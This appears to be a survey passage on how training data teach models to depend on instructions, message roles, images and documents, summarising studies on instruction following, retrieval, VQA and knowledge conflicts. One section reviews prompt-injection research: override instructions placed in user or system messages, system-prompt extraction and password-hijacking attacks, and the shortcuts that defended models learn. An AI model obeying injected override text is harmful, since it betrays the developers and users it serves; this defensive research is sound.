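Larger models generally followed the unusual instruction more often, with exceptions such as the 27-billion-parameter model on arithmetic. The instruction's wording mattered a great deal for medium-sized models. On a set of financial sentences, for example, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57% over three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points.

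The 2-billion-parameter model kept the correct option in 98% of the reading questions, so the unusual instruction had almost no effect on its choice. A small model might understand the instruction but be unable to carry it out, since it has to find the correct answer and then change it without writing out any reasoning. But a model that tried and failed would probably choose a different option at least sometimes.

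### Agents that continue without a task

Language agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can also guess what to do next from the record of what they have already done. If an agent has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, the obvious next step is to put the book there, even if the user asked for something else.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through tasks in three simulated environments. The prompt allowed the agent to ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of responses in a household simulator, 36.7% in a science simulator and 94.6% in an online shop. In the household simulator, it acted in 99.7% of responses when the context suggested a specific next step, but in only 28.9% when it had an open choice.

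An agent that acts even when given no task might still follow a task when given one. Liu and colleagues therefore also replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. They repeated this test while fine-tuning seven models on recordings of completed tasks. In most settings, the models took the recorded action more often as training went on. Training a model to restate the task before acting did not solve the problem. One such model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

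To counter this, Liu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. For each recorded response, they compute

ρ = (loss on the response with a replacement task) / (loss on the response with the original task).

A higher ratio means that the response depends more on the task. The penalty applies when ρ falls below its value at the start of fine-tuning, ρ₀:

penalty = 0.3 × max(0, ln ρ₀ − ln ρ).

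Suppose the losses start at 2.0 with the replacement task and 1.0 with the original, so ρ₀ is 2. If training lowers them to 0.3 and 0.2, the model predicts the response better with either task, but ρ falls to 1.5 and the penalty is about 0.09.

The method does not need a correct response for the replacement task, so it takes less work than collecting counterfactual examples. But it can wrongly penalise a model when both tasks require the same next step.

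On types of tasks not in training, the penalty raised the average success rate of Qwen3-8B from 42.5% to 47.6% and made the model repeat unsuitable actions less often. The replacement task had to be similar to the original. In the science simulator, similar replacements raised success from 25.4% to 32.3%, while random ones gave 24.7%. This may be because a random task makes the recorded response so implausible that the model can tell the two tasks apart without using their details.

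### How many different instructions does a model need?

Even when a model needs the instruction to solve every training example, it may learn to follow only the instructions it has seen. *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) studied this with small transformers trained from scratch to rewrite strings. Each example gives a rule and a string, and the model replaces the first match. For instance, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". Another rule would change the same word differently, so the model cannot get the answer from the string alone.

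In one experiment, the training set stayed at one million examples while the number of rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules consistently failed on new ones, although each training rule appeared over 3,000 times. Models trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded. With few rules, a model can presumably learn each one separately instead of learning how to apply any given rule.

The rules also had to vary. Models trained on 500 or fewer rules with highly repetitive patterns never generalised to less repetitive ones. Similar variety may have helped symbol tuning, which used roughly 30,000 arbitrary labels.

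Many instruction datasets instead pair one instruction with many inputs. If each task has its own kind of input, such as film reviews for sentiment and news articles for summaries, the input alone can reveal the task. In *MUFFIN*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reversed this by collecting many instructions for each input. They asked ChatGPT to list aspects of a text and suggest tasks based on each one, and also reused suitable instructions written by people. The dataset has 1,463 inputs with an average of about 46 instructions each. If an input has 46 equally likely instructions, knowing the input leaves about 5.5 bits of uncertainty about the instruction, so the instruction can add at most that much information about the output.

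On three of four benchmarks, models trained on this dataset did better than models trained on earlier machine-generated datasets. The benchmarks measured accuracy on new tasks, so they do not directly show whether the models had become more sensitive to changes in the instruction. In a sample of 200 examples from the dataset, only 72.5% had a valid instruction, a suitable input and a correct output.

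### Search data in which the instruction decides

Search is a particularly clear case where training data can make an instruction necessary. A retriever ranks documents by how well they match a query, and a user may add an instruction such as "only films made before 2022". According to *FollowIR* (2024), early instruction-trained retrievers typically had one handwritten instruction for each dataset. An instruction that is the same for every query in a dataset cannot help a model choose between that dataset's documents.

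In *Promptriever*, Weller, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a separate instruction for each of about 490,000 queries. But the relevant passage usually stayed the same, so a retriever could still find it from the query alone. The researchers therefore added instruction negatives, which are passages that fit the query but not the instruction. For example, one query asks about a type of volcanic eruption, and its instruction also asks how such volcanoes form. A passage that names the type but does not explain how the volcanoes form is then a wrong answer.

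GPT-4o wrote these passages, and another model removed those that did not have the intended relevance. To measure the effect, Weller and colleagues used p-MRR, a score for how a retriever changes its ranking when the instruction changes. It runs from −100 (doing the opposite of the instruction) to 100 (following it perfectly), and 0 means no change.

| Training data | p-MRR on FollowIR |
|---|---|
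| Queries without instructions | −3.1 |
| Instructions paired with the wrong queries | −0.9 |
| Instructions paired with the right queries | 5.7 |
| The same, with instruction negatives | 8.8 |
| The same, with about twice as much data | 11.2 |

The paper states that models trained without instruction negatives ignore the instructions, but the score of 5.7 contradicts this. One likely reason for the score is that the language model was given the relevant passage when it wrote the instruction, so the instruction describes that passage in more detail than the query does, which can help the retriever find it. Adding instruction negatives still improved results further.

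Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-View Training for Instruction-Following Information Retrieval*, went further by using the same two documents twice. Under the original instruction, document A is relevant and document B is an instruction negative. A language model then writes a second instruction for the same query that makes B relevant and A irrelevant. If both versions are equally common, a retriever that ignores the instruction can only guess which document is right. *Towards Better Instruction Following Retrieval Models* (2025) builds negatives by changing either the instruction or the query, so that a retriever needs both.

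Zeng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size on FollowIR and on two parts of another benchmark, InfoSearch, where instructions specify a document's length or keywords. The first three columns show p-MRR scores, and the last shows how well the model finds relevant documents overall.

| Training data | FollowIR | Length | Keywords | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480,000 examples with instructions | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 21.3 |
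| Half of these replaced with reversed examples | 7.6 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 19.7 |
| 440,000 with instructions, 440,000 without | 5.3 | −23.2 | −49.7 | 20.9 |
| 440,000 with instructions, 440,000 reversed | 8.3 | 31.9 | 12.1 | 21.4 |

In the smaller comparison, reversed examples improved instruction following but lowered search quality, perhaps because the model saw fewer distinct queries and documents. In the larger comparison, reversed examples improved both.

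Adding examples without instructions made the model respond in the wrong direction to instructions about length and keywords. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such examples overwhelm the training signal from instructions. But the score on FollowIR hardly changed. Weller and colleagues also used equal amounts of data with and without instructions in their comparisons, and their much larger retriever still learned to follow instructions. The harm may depend on the model or the kind of instruction.

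### Why the sender of a message matters

A prompt often contains text from several sources, each with a role. A system message comes from the model's provider, a developer message from the company building an application, and a user message from the person using it. A tool message contains something the model has retrieved, such as a web page or the output of a program. Special markers show where each message begins and which role it has.

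Any of these messages can contain text that reads like an instruction. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model is only supposed to process. Anyone can write a sentence that sounds authoritative, so the model has to decide whether to follow an instruction based on where it came from.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction hierarchy, a policy that OpenAI trains its models to follow, which prioritizes instructions by role in the order system, developer, user, tool. The model starts with all possible responses and goes through the roles in that order. At each step it keeps only the responses that satisfy that role's instructions, but if none would remain, it ignores those instructions. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the developer asks for English and the user asks for French, the model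 should answer in English without revealing the PIN.

If every malicious instruction in the training data comes from a user, a model can learn to refuse certain phrases wherever they appear, rather than use the message's role. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on an earlier version of the instruction hierarchy. In the test, each system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and each user made one of them. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore these restrictions, either to the user's message or to the system message.

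| Model | Refusals with the override in the user's message | Refusals with the override in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| After fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The model should refuse in the first case, because the user has no authority to lift the restrictions. The right response in the second case is less clear, because the system message contradicts itself. But a model that uses roles should treat the two cases differently, and the fine-tuned model treated them almost the same. It would have scored almost perfectly on an ordinary security test, which would have included only the first case.

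Other studies have found similar shortcuts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to resist injected instructions may refuse harmless requests because of a single suspicious word or because the task comes late in the prompt. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) finds that models' internal representations of a message's role depend more on its writing style than on its role markers.

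### Task type and position in place of role

Wang and colleagues trained models only on harmless examples and then tested them on attacks, so that they could study role learning without teaching the models to recognise attacks. In each training example, the system message sets a task, and the user's message can be read either as material for that task or as a request of its own. One system message tells the model to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or hypothetical. The user writes "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct output is "Hypothetical".

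The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 such examples with 50 different system instructions. The model became much better at resisting attacks, but in one failure it followed a user's request to check grammar instead of the system's instruction to check a password. Grammar checking resembled the system tasks in the training data. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's outputs mostly stayed the same, so it had apparently learned to follow certain kinds of task regardless of which message contained them.

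To fix this, they added training examples that swapped the two contents and gave the output that the new system message required. The same text then appeared in both roles, so the model could no longer infer its role from its task type. The table shows the percentage of attacks that the model resisted. The first three sets of attacks try to extract the system message, and the last tries to make the model grant access without a password.

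| Training | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust Extraction | TensorTrust Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Original training data | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
| With exchanged contents added | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |

The improved model still relied on another cue, the position of the system's main instruction, which always came at the start of the text in the training data. When Wang and colleagues put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction, the model became much more likely to follow the user instead. The same sentences had much less effect when they came after the main instruction.

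In a simplified test, the first insertion lowered accuracy from 100% to below 50%. To rule out the meaning of the added sentences as the cause, the researchers inserted meaningless filler instead. In another test, they added no text and changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. In both cases, the model followed the system instruction less as its distance from the start increased. The model seemed to give special authority to whatever came first and to treat later instructions about equally.

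### Patching the data or strengthening the signal

Adding examples with general sentences before the main instruction reduced this second problem too. But Wang and colleagues argue that fixing shortcuts one at a time could go on forever, because any training set is likely to contain others. They suggest that models rely on such cues because the markers between messages signal role too weakly. In the terms of the earlier experiments on shortcut learning, role is perfectly predictive but not very available.

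They therefore changed the position numbers to make the role easier to detect. Normally, if the last system token has number 8, the first user token has number 9. Their method adds a fixed gap, so with a gap of 512 the first user token has number 521. The numbers still increase by one within each message, which preserves word order. The gap shifts the position of every user token, whereas an ordinary marker appears only at the boundary between messages.

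With the original training data, the gap raised Llama's resistance from 33% to 62% on TensorTrust Extraction and from 86% to 94% on Gandalf Ignore. It made little difference on TensorTrust Hijacking (33% to 37%) and lowered resistance on Gandalf Summarization from 90% to 85%. Training the embeddings of the role markers, another way to strengthen the signal, had little effect. Accuracy on ordinary password checks fell only slightly, from 98% to 96% or 97% depending on the size of the gap.

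On this data, exchanging the contents worked better than the gap on three of the four sets and equally well on the fourth. The gap was more useful when combined with the exchange. Among models trained on the exchanged contents, those with the gap did better on prompts with added sentences than those with any of the alternatives, including extra training examples for that specific problem. The results support strengthening the role signal in addition to patching the data, but not instead of patching it. The experiments had only two roles and did not test how well the method would separate four.

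### The design of IH-Challenge

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI built IH-Challenge to train models on conflicts between roles using reinforcement learning. They followed three rules in designing the tasks:

1. **The task itself is easy.** A model should fail because it followed the wrong message, not because the work was too hard.
2. **A short program can grade the response.** This avoids relying on another language model, which the model in training might learn to fool.
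3. **The tasks vary enough that no simple habit earns a high reward.** Refusing whenever a password appears, for example, should not work.

The dataset has four families of tasks. In the first, a higher-priority message sets one constraint, such as including the word "kiwi". The second combines two to six constraints. The third asks the model to find information in a message, such as the last city mentioned, and return it in a strict format. The fourth contains harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as failure. In one of these, the model is given a password and told that it is not confidential.

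The researchers fix the higher-priority message and the grading program in advance, but leave the lower-priority message blank. During training, another language model fills in the blank with an instruction intended to cause a violation. This attacking model tries several versions against the model being trained and revises them based on the results, so the conflicts become harder as the trained model improves. The trained model could memorise a fixed set of attacks more easily.

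Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average robustness over 16 evaluations from 84.1% to 94.1%. People who could keep revising their attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks against the trained model, compared with 36.2% against the original. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. So the training also helped with conflicts that a short program could not grade. However, an attacker trained specifically against the model succeeded more and more often.

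The model did not achieve this by refusing more. Its score on harmless requests from the IH-Challenge families rose from 79% to 100%, though these requests resembled its training data. On a similar test built from TensorTrust, its score was almost unchanged, going from 91% to 90%. Its scores on science and mathematics questions stayed about the same. In ordinary conversations, its win rate against OpenAI's earlier model o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

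Removing task families from training shows why the harmless requests matter. Higher is better in every column.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoiding needless refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four families | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without the harmless requests | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Only multiple constraints and strict formats | 92.4% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 75.1% |

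Trained without the harmless requests, the model looked slightly more robust and safer, but it refused more often and was much less helpful. A developer who measured only resistance to attacks would have chosen the worse training set.

The harmless requests keep a model from learning to refuse just because content looks suspicious, but the model can still rely on cues other than the role. The attacks always come from the lower-priority role, whose message also comes later in an ordinary conversation. A model could therefore do well by distrusting user and tool messages, or later messages, without learning the full order of priority.

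Consistent with this, robustness rose from 84% to 95% in conflicts between system and user messages, and from 83% to 95% between developer and user messages, but stayed at 86% between system and developer messages. In system-developer conflicts, the model has to override the developer, whom it should obey over a user. Swapping the contents of the two messages, as Wang and colleagues did, would test more directly whether the model had learned the order of priority.

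## What makes a model use a supplied image or document over what it already believes?

A pretrained model can often answer a question without using the image or document in the prompt, because it learned the relevant facts in earlier training. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two almost identical examples. In one, a document says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The other replaces Emmy with Einstein. A model needs the document to answer the question about Emmy, but it may already know that Einstein played the violin.

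Stored knowledge therefore acts like another input, and the model needs the supplied evidence only for examples it could not already answer. A document can reduce the log loss on an example by at most −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer without the document. If p is 95% for Einstein and 5% for Emmy, the document can reduce the loss by at most 0.07 bits for Einstein and 4.3 bits for Emmy.

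Whether a model needs a supplied document depends on what the model already knows. A larger model usually knows more facts, so a dataset that forces a small model to read its documents may not force a large one to.

### One question, two images

Models could guess many answers in the original VQA dataset from the question alone. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced its successor, VQA v2, which used balanced pairs, each with one question and two similar images that require different answers. For example, one photo might show two dogs and the other three.

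A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both images, so it gets at most one right. Knowing more doesn't help, because no single answer is correct for both. Models that had done well on the original data did markedly worse on the balanced data, which suggests that part of their accuracy had come from guessing.

Balanced pairs did not remove every bias, and *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists later tests that found shortcuts. In VQA-CP (2018), the common answers to each type of question differed between training and testing, and accuracy fell sharply. VQA-CE (2021) tested for shortcuts that combine the question with the image, and many methods for reducing bias did not work against them. For instance, a model might answer "tennis" whenever the question contains "sport" and the image contains a racket. This shortcut uses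 the image, so a balanced pair may not expose it.

### Training sets filtered for image dependence

Instead of finding a second image for each question, developers can discard questions that don't need the first one. VisNec did this by comparing a model's loss with and without the image. Ye and colleagues used other models' answers to select 641 training questions about everyday photographs from five existing datasets:

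1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model, judged 11 times whether each question needed at least two visual steps, with each step depending on the one before. The researchers kept the 2,118 questions that got at least seven positive judgements.
2. Three language models each tried these questions twice without the image. The researchers discarded a question if any of the models got it right both times.
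3. This left 691 questions, of which they set aside 50 for validation.

The second step removed about two thirds of the questions that had passed the first. If every question had four options, random guessing would have removed about 18%, so luck explains only part of the drop. Asking a strong model whether a question needs the image is evidently a poor substitute for testing whether other models can answer without it.

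Ye and colleagues then used the 641 questions to train two systems with reinforcement learning. One was an ordinary vision-language model. In the other, called VISTA, a language model without access to the image sends simple questions, such as how many cups are on a table, to a separate vision model. The vision model refuses questions that call for interpretation, and its weights stay fixed during training.

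Both systems were tested on SpuriVerse, a benchmark of photographs with misleading cues. One question is whether some men are assembling parts of a building. The men were not assembling anything, but the untrained vision-language model answered "yes" because of the scaffolding and the men's clothes.

| System | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, reasoning in steps | 47.4% | 44.5% |
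| Language model questioning a vision model | 46.3% | 53.8% |

The filtered questions did not make the ordinary model more robust. One likely reason is that they require the image without specifying which part of it to use, and the scaffolding is also in the image. The researchers used a learning rate ten times higher for VISTA's language model, which weakens the comparison. They trained neither system on unfiltered questions, so the results do not show how much the filter helped.

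Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) compare filtered and unfiltered data in *UniVLR*. They train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason in a short sequence of internal visual tokens instead of written words. The training examples include helper images, such as crops and highlighted regions, that show how to solve a visual problem.

Before training, they gave the same 7-billion-parameter model each puzzle with its original image but no helper images, and discarded the puzzles it solved. This fits the idea that whether a puzzle requires helper images depends on the model. They also discarded puzzles that a 72-billion-parameter model got wrong even with the helper material, and those with very long or wide helper images. In the second stage of training, they mixed the remaining puzzles, about 21,500 of 40,000, with simpler examples.

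| Data in the second stage | V* (finding small details) | HRBench8K (very large images) | MME-RealWorld-Lite (practical scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler examples and filtered puzzles | 82.7 | 68.8 | 50.7 |
| Simpler examples and unfiltered puzzles | 79.1 | 65.5 | 49.9 |
| Simpler examples only | 81.5 | 66.3 | 49.8 |

On the first two benchmarks, adding unfiltered puzzles gave lower scores than adding none. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts in puzzles that the model could already solve. However, V* has only 191 questions, so the drop from 82.7 to 79.1 is about seven answers. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, the unfiltered data lowered the perception score from 54.5 to 51.8 but raised the reasoning score from 44.7 to 47.1.

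The experiment applied all the filters together, so the benefit may have come from removing faulty puzzles. The model also always had the original image, so the filter tested only whether the model needed the helper images.

### Why reliance on documents rises and then falls

One would expect instruction tuning to teach a language model to use documents in its prompt, since many of the training tasks include one. Goyal and colleagues found that it does so only at first. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets and repeatedly tested them on prompts that contradicted their stored knowledge:

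- biographies of 500 real people with some of the facts changed
- 400 questions about passages describing fictional world events
- requests to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

Llama2-7B's average reliance on the prompt rose from about 30% to 60% during training on the TULU dataset, then fell to around 35%. On the fictional events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The researchers call this context-parametric inversion, where "parametric" refers to knowledge stored in a model's parameters, or weights. The same pattern appeared with all three models and all three datasets, and telling the model to prioritise the prompt did not prevent the fall.

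The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data. Meanwhile, average performance kept improving on standard benchmarks, including SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. A developer who used those benchmarks to decide when to stop would train well past the peak.

Goyal and colleagues tested two simple explanations for why the models relied less on context after fine-tuning. One was that fine-tuning taught the models facts that contradicted the test documents, but reliance still fell after they removed any overlap between the training data and those documents. The other was that too many training examples had no document or other context. Reliance still fell when they trained only on the roughly 30% of the Alpaca dataset that depends on context.

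Their explanation is that the training data mix examples like Emmy's, where the model needs the document, with examples like Einstein's, where it does not. At first the model does badly on the Emmy examples, so they dominate training and the model learns to use the document. After that, most of the remaining loss comes from the Einstein examples, where stored knowledge can make the model still more confident.

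Suppose 20% of the examples are like Emmy's, with an average loss of 4 bits, and 80% are like Einstein's, with an average loss of 0.5 bits. The Emmy examples then account for two thirds of the total loss. If training lowers the average loss to 0.05 bits on the Emmy examples and 0.1 bits on the Einstein examples, the Einstein examples account for almost 90% of the remaining loss.

Training on redundant examples can therefore make a model unlearn reading the document, much as in-weights learning displaced in-context learning in long training runs. A transformer's attention weights add up to one, so more attention to a familiar name in the question leaves less for the document.

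Goyal and colleagues prove that this happens in a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. In a full-sized Llama model, attention to the document also rose and then fell, though they do not claim that this caused the change in behaviour. They attribute the fall to examples like Einstein's, based on both the proof and their experiments. Filtering those examples out of the training data is therefore a possible remedy, although the remedies they tried brought only limited gains.

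### Training with documents, and marking when they matter

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, fine-tuned three base models on 29,000 examples, once with relevant documents and once without. They then tested both versions of each model on 11 information-seeking tests, with documents supplied. One test, NQ-Conflict, uses documents that contradict the models' stored knowledge. The table shows the scores of the versions trained without documents first, followed by those trained with them.

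| Base model | Average of 11 tests | NQ-Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 59.2 | 54.1 → 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 → 61.5 | 60.7 → 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 → 66.5 | 58.2 → 71.0 |

This is consistent with context-parametric inversion. Lee and colleagues compared models at the end of training, so reliance may have peaked earlier and still ended higher in the models trained with documents.

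The effect also carried over to images. Lee and colleagues turned both kinds of language model into vision-language models with identical further training. On POPE, the test for invented objects, the versions trained with documents scored 0.4 to 0.9 points higher. On LLaVA-Wild, a test of longer answers, they scored over 17 points higher, but the researchers had changed its grading to penalise made-up details more heavily.

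Training with documents made these models worse at answering from memory. For a single model, the best balance came from a training mix in which about half the examples included a document. Using two models worked better still, one for prompts that contained a document and one for all other prompts. However, this setup checks only whether a document is present, so it would also send prompts with irrelevant documents to the model trained to rely on them.

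*Dancing in Chains* (2024) found a larger tradeoff in an earlier experiment. Fine-tuning the chat model Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a document made its answers more faithful to the document but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of the drop.

A model might avoid this trade-off if the prompt indicated which source to use. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) developed such a method in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*. They had found that instruction tuning made most of the eight models they tested worse at retrieving a sentence hidden in a long text. Performance recovered when they removed the markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, recall rose from 92.1% to 95.8%. The model could still retrieve the sentence, but it attended less to the text when the markers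 showed that the text came from the user.

Their method gives each training response a context-dependency score. For each token in the response, they add up how much each attention head in one middle layer attends to the user's text, and keep the largest total. The score is the average of these totals over the response. If it exceeds a threshold, they add a special marker to the instruction. They found that few examples in common instruction datasets depend on the context by this measure.

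When the model is in use, adding the marker signals that the answer should come from the prompt. On four tasks that depend on a supplied text, models trained this way did better than models with ordinary fine-tuning, and they did about as well on general tasks. The score is only a rough guide to reliance. Someone also has to decide when to add the marker, although an application that always supplies a relevant document could add it automatically.

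### Documents that contradict what the model knows

A more direct remedy is to train on documents that contradict what the model already believes. If the document says that Einstein played the flute, and the correct answer in training is "flute", a model that relies on its stored knowledge that he played the violin will get the answer wrong. A model that gave "flute" a probability of 1% without the document can reduce its loss on that answer by up to 6.6 bits by reading it. Researchers can easily produce these counterfactual examples by replacing a name, place or object in both the document and the answer.

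The model might learn the false facts themselves. Lee and colleagues tested this by training models on false answers with and without the matching documents. The models trained with documents memorised fewer of the false answers and kept more of their original knowledge, presumably because they could get the false answer from the document instead of storing it.

The benefits may not extend far beyond the training format. Goyal and colleagues found that training on question-answering examples with altered names improved question answering but did not help when the prompt conflicted with the model's memory in other ways. They also tried updating only the parts of the network that determine where attention goes, to limit how many new facts the model could store. This increased reliance on the prompt in some tasks but could lower scores on standard benchmarks.

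*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) combines training with markers for individual statements. The method splits a document into single statements and keeps those most similar to the question. A small classifier then uses the model's activations to predict which statements contradict its stored knowledge. The method marks these statements, and fine-tuning rewards the model for attending to them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 94.3% on single-step questions about altered documents, and from 44.9% to 55.7% on SQuAD.

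In the tests with altered documents, the correct answer is always the one given in the document. A model could score well by relying on every document it gets, so a high score does not show that it can distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

### How counterfactual training can teach copying

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, studied questions that require a model to override one fact and keep another. They trained small transformers on an artificial network of facts until the models could combine two facts to answer questions they had not seen. They then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of three kinds of question, all beginning with a false premise, and tested each kind separately. The examples in the table use real places for illustration.

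| Test split | Example | Correct answer | Copying the premise | Ignoring the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The premise changes the first step | If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | Spain (wrong) | French (wrong) |
| The premise changes the second step | If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | Italy | Italy (right) | France (wrong) |
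| The premise is irrelevant | If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | France | Canada (wrong) | France (right) |

A model that always copies the premise solves only a third of the training examples, and so does one that always ignores it. To solve them all, a model has to use the premise where it applies and its stored knowledge everywhere else.

Fine-tuning still failed to teach this. The models quickly learned to repeat the place named in the premise, which gave them high accuracy on the second split. They never did well on irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the training data. Simple forgetting is unlikely to explain this, because the same models reached perfect accuracy when fine-tuned to write out the two steps of an ordinary question.

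Accuracy was much higher when Yamin and colleagues mixed the same kinds of counterfactual questions into the original training, approaching 100% on even the worst split. Marking these questions with a special token made the models learn faster but was not necessary. Yamin and colleagues warn that adding counterfactual data this early can harm performance on factual questions.

Large commercial models had the opposite problem. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were given a premise and asked whether one event causes another. They did well when the premise agreed with common knowledge or was irrelevant, but their accuracy was close to chance when it contradicted common knowledge. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual examples improved its accuracy on contradictory premises only slightly. Yamin and colleagues suggest that these models had already been trained heavily to be factually accurate, which would make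 them less likely to follow a false premise. In a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on irrelevant premises, as it had in the artificial setting.

### Which source should win?

Before writing counterfactual examples, a designer has to decide which answer is right when a document and the model's memory disagree. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this in *CUB*, a benchmark for methods that change how models use documents. They score answers on whether the model follows a relevant document, even against its own knowledge, and whether it gives the same answer with an irrelevant document as with none. They prefer a relevant document to the model's knowledge because the document may be more up to date than the training data.

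A relevant document should override only the facts it addresses. If a document places Paris in Italy, the model should still answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

A relevant document can also be wrong. The model should follow it when the user asks about the document's contents or poses a hypothetical question, or when the source is likely to be more current or reliable than the model's memory. Otherwise, it should point out the disagreement. Training prompts with altered facts should therefore make clear that the answer must come from the document, or they will teach the model to accept false claims in general. A model that accepts a document's facts need not obey instructions in it, which have the low authority of a tool message.

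To teach a model when to use a document, the training data need to include both cases where it should and cases where it should not. One method Hagström and colleagues tested fine-tunes models on four kinds of context.

| Context in training | Where the answer should come from | Shortcut it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and consistent with memory | Either source | None |
| Relevant but in conflict with memory | The document | Always answering from memory |
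| Irrelevant | Memory | Always copying the document |
| Empty | Memory | Depending on having a document |

Hagström and colleagues compared this method with six others, using 11 language models and three datasets. One dataset, NQ, has questions from a search engine. Its irrelevant passages are hard to dismiss because each comes from the same Wikipedia page as the correct passage, and a ranking model judged it the most relevant of the remaining passages. The table shows each combination of model and method that no other combination beat on one measure without doing worse on the other.

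| Model and method | Follows relevant documents | Keeps its own answer when the document is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned on the four kinds of context | 74.2% | 46.3% |
| Qwen 32B, instruction-tuned, with adjusted output probabilities | 67.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen 32B, with adjusted output probabilities | 65.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned, with separate checks for relevance and faithfulness | 59.1% | 73.3% |

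The fine-tuned model followed relevant documents most often, but an irrelevant document changed its answer more than half the time. So including irrelevant contexts in training did not solve the copying problem. The second column measures only whether the answer stayed the same, so a model also loses points if an imperfect passage helps it correct a mistake.

Pythia, an older model, followed relevant statements more often after fine-tuning. Its score on CounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements, rose from 78.3% to 82.5%. When the statement was irrelevant, the model kept its own answer slightly less often (89.4%, down from 91.5%).

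Averaged over all models and kinds of context, none of the seven methods made much difference on NQ or on DRUID, a fact-checking dataset. Some methods brought models close to a perfect score when CounterFact statements contradicted what the models had learned, but they did not achieve similar gains on NQ or DRUID. DRUID provides little evidence about irrelevant documents, because only about 17 of its 4,302 test examples (0.4%) involve them.

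On CounterFact, models that were more confident of an answer beforehand were less likely to follow a statement that contradicted it, but better at ignoring irrelevant statements. Larger models generally did worse on this dataset, which Hagström and colleagues attribute to stronger stored knowledge and to statements too short to override it. A mixture of contexts that works for a small model may therefore need more conflicting examples, or more convincing documents, for a larger one.

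## How are reward models and activation explainers kept reading the right evidence?

Developers also use models to oversee other models, and these models can rely on the wrong input too. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer. Developers use the scores to train language models, pick the best of several answers and select training data. An activation explainer answers questions about another model's internal state using that model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. A reward model that ignores the prompt may reward style, and an explainer may just repeat what anyone could learn from the text instead of using the activations.

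### How preference data let a scorer ignore the prompt

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that people preferred. Many use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)).

Here r(x,A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If A scores two points higher than B, the probability is about 88%.

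In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out that both answers in a pair are on topic, so the data never include a good answer paired with the wrong prompt. A reward model can then learn from features of the answers alone. If the preferred answer is longer in 80% of pairs, picking the longer answer gives 80% accuracy. In their data, the preferred answer was longer in about 60% of pairs.

The answers also tend to reveal the prompt, so the prompt may add little information about the label. For example, someone who reads two recipes for lentil soup can guess what the user asked for. Ignoring the prompt is a different fault from judging only style, because a scorer that never reads the prompt could still judge whether the recipes would work.

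In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reward models choose among several solutions to each math problem. They then removed the problem from the reward model's input or replaced it with another one. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four benchmarks.

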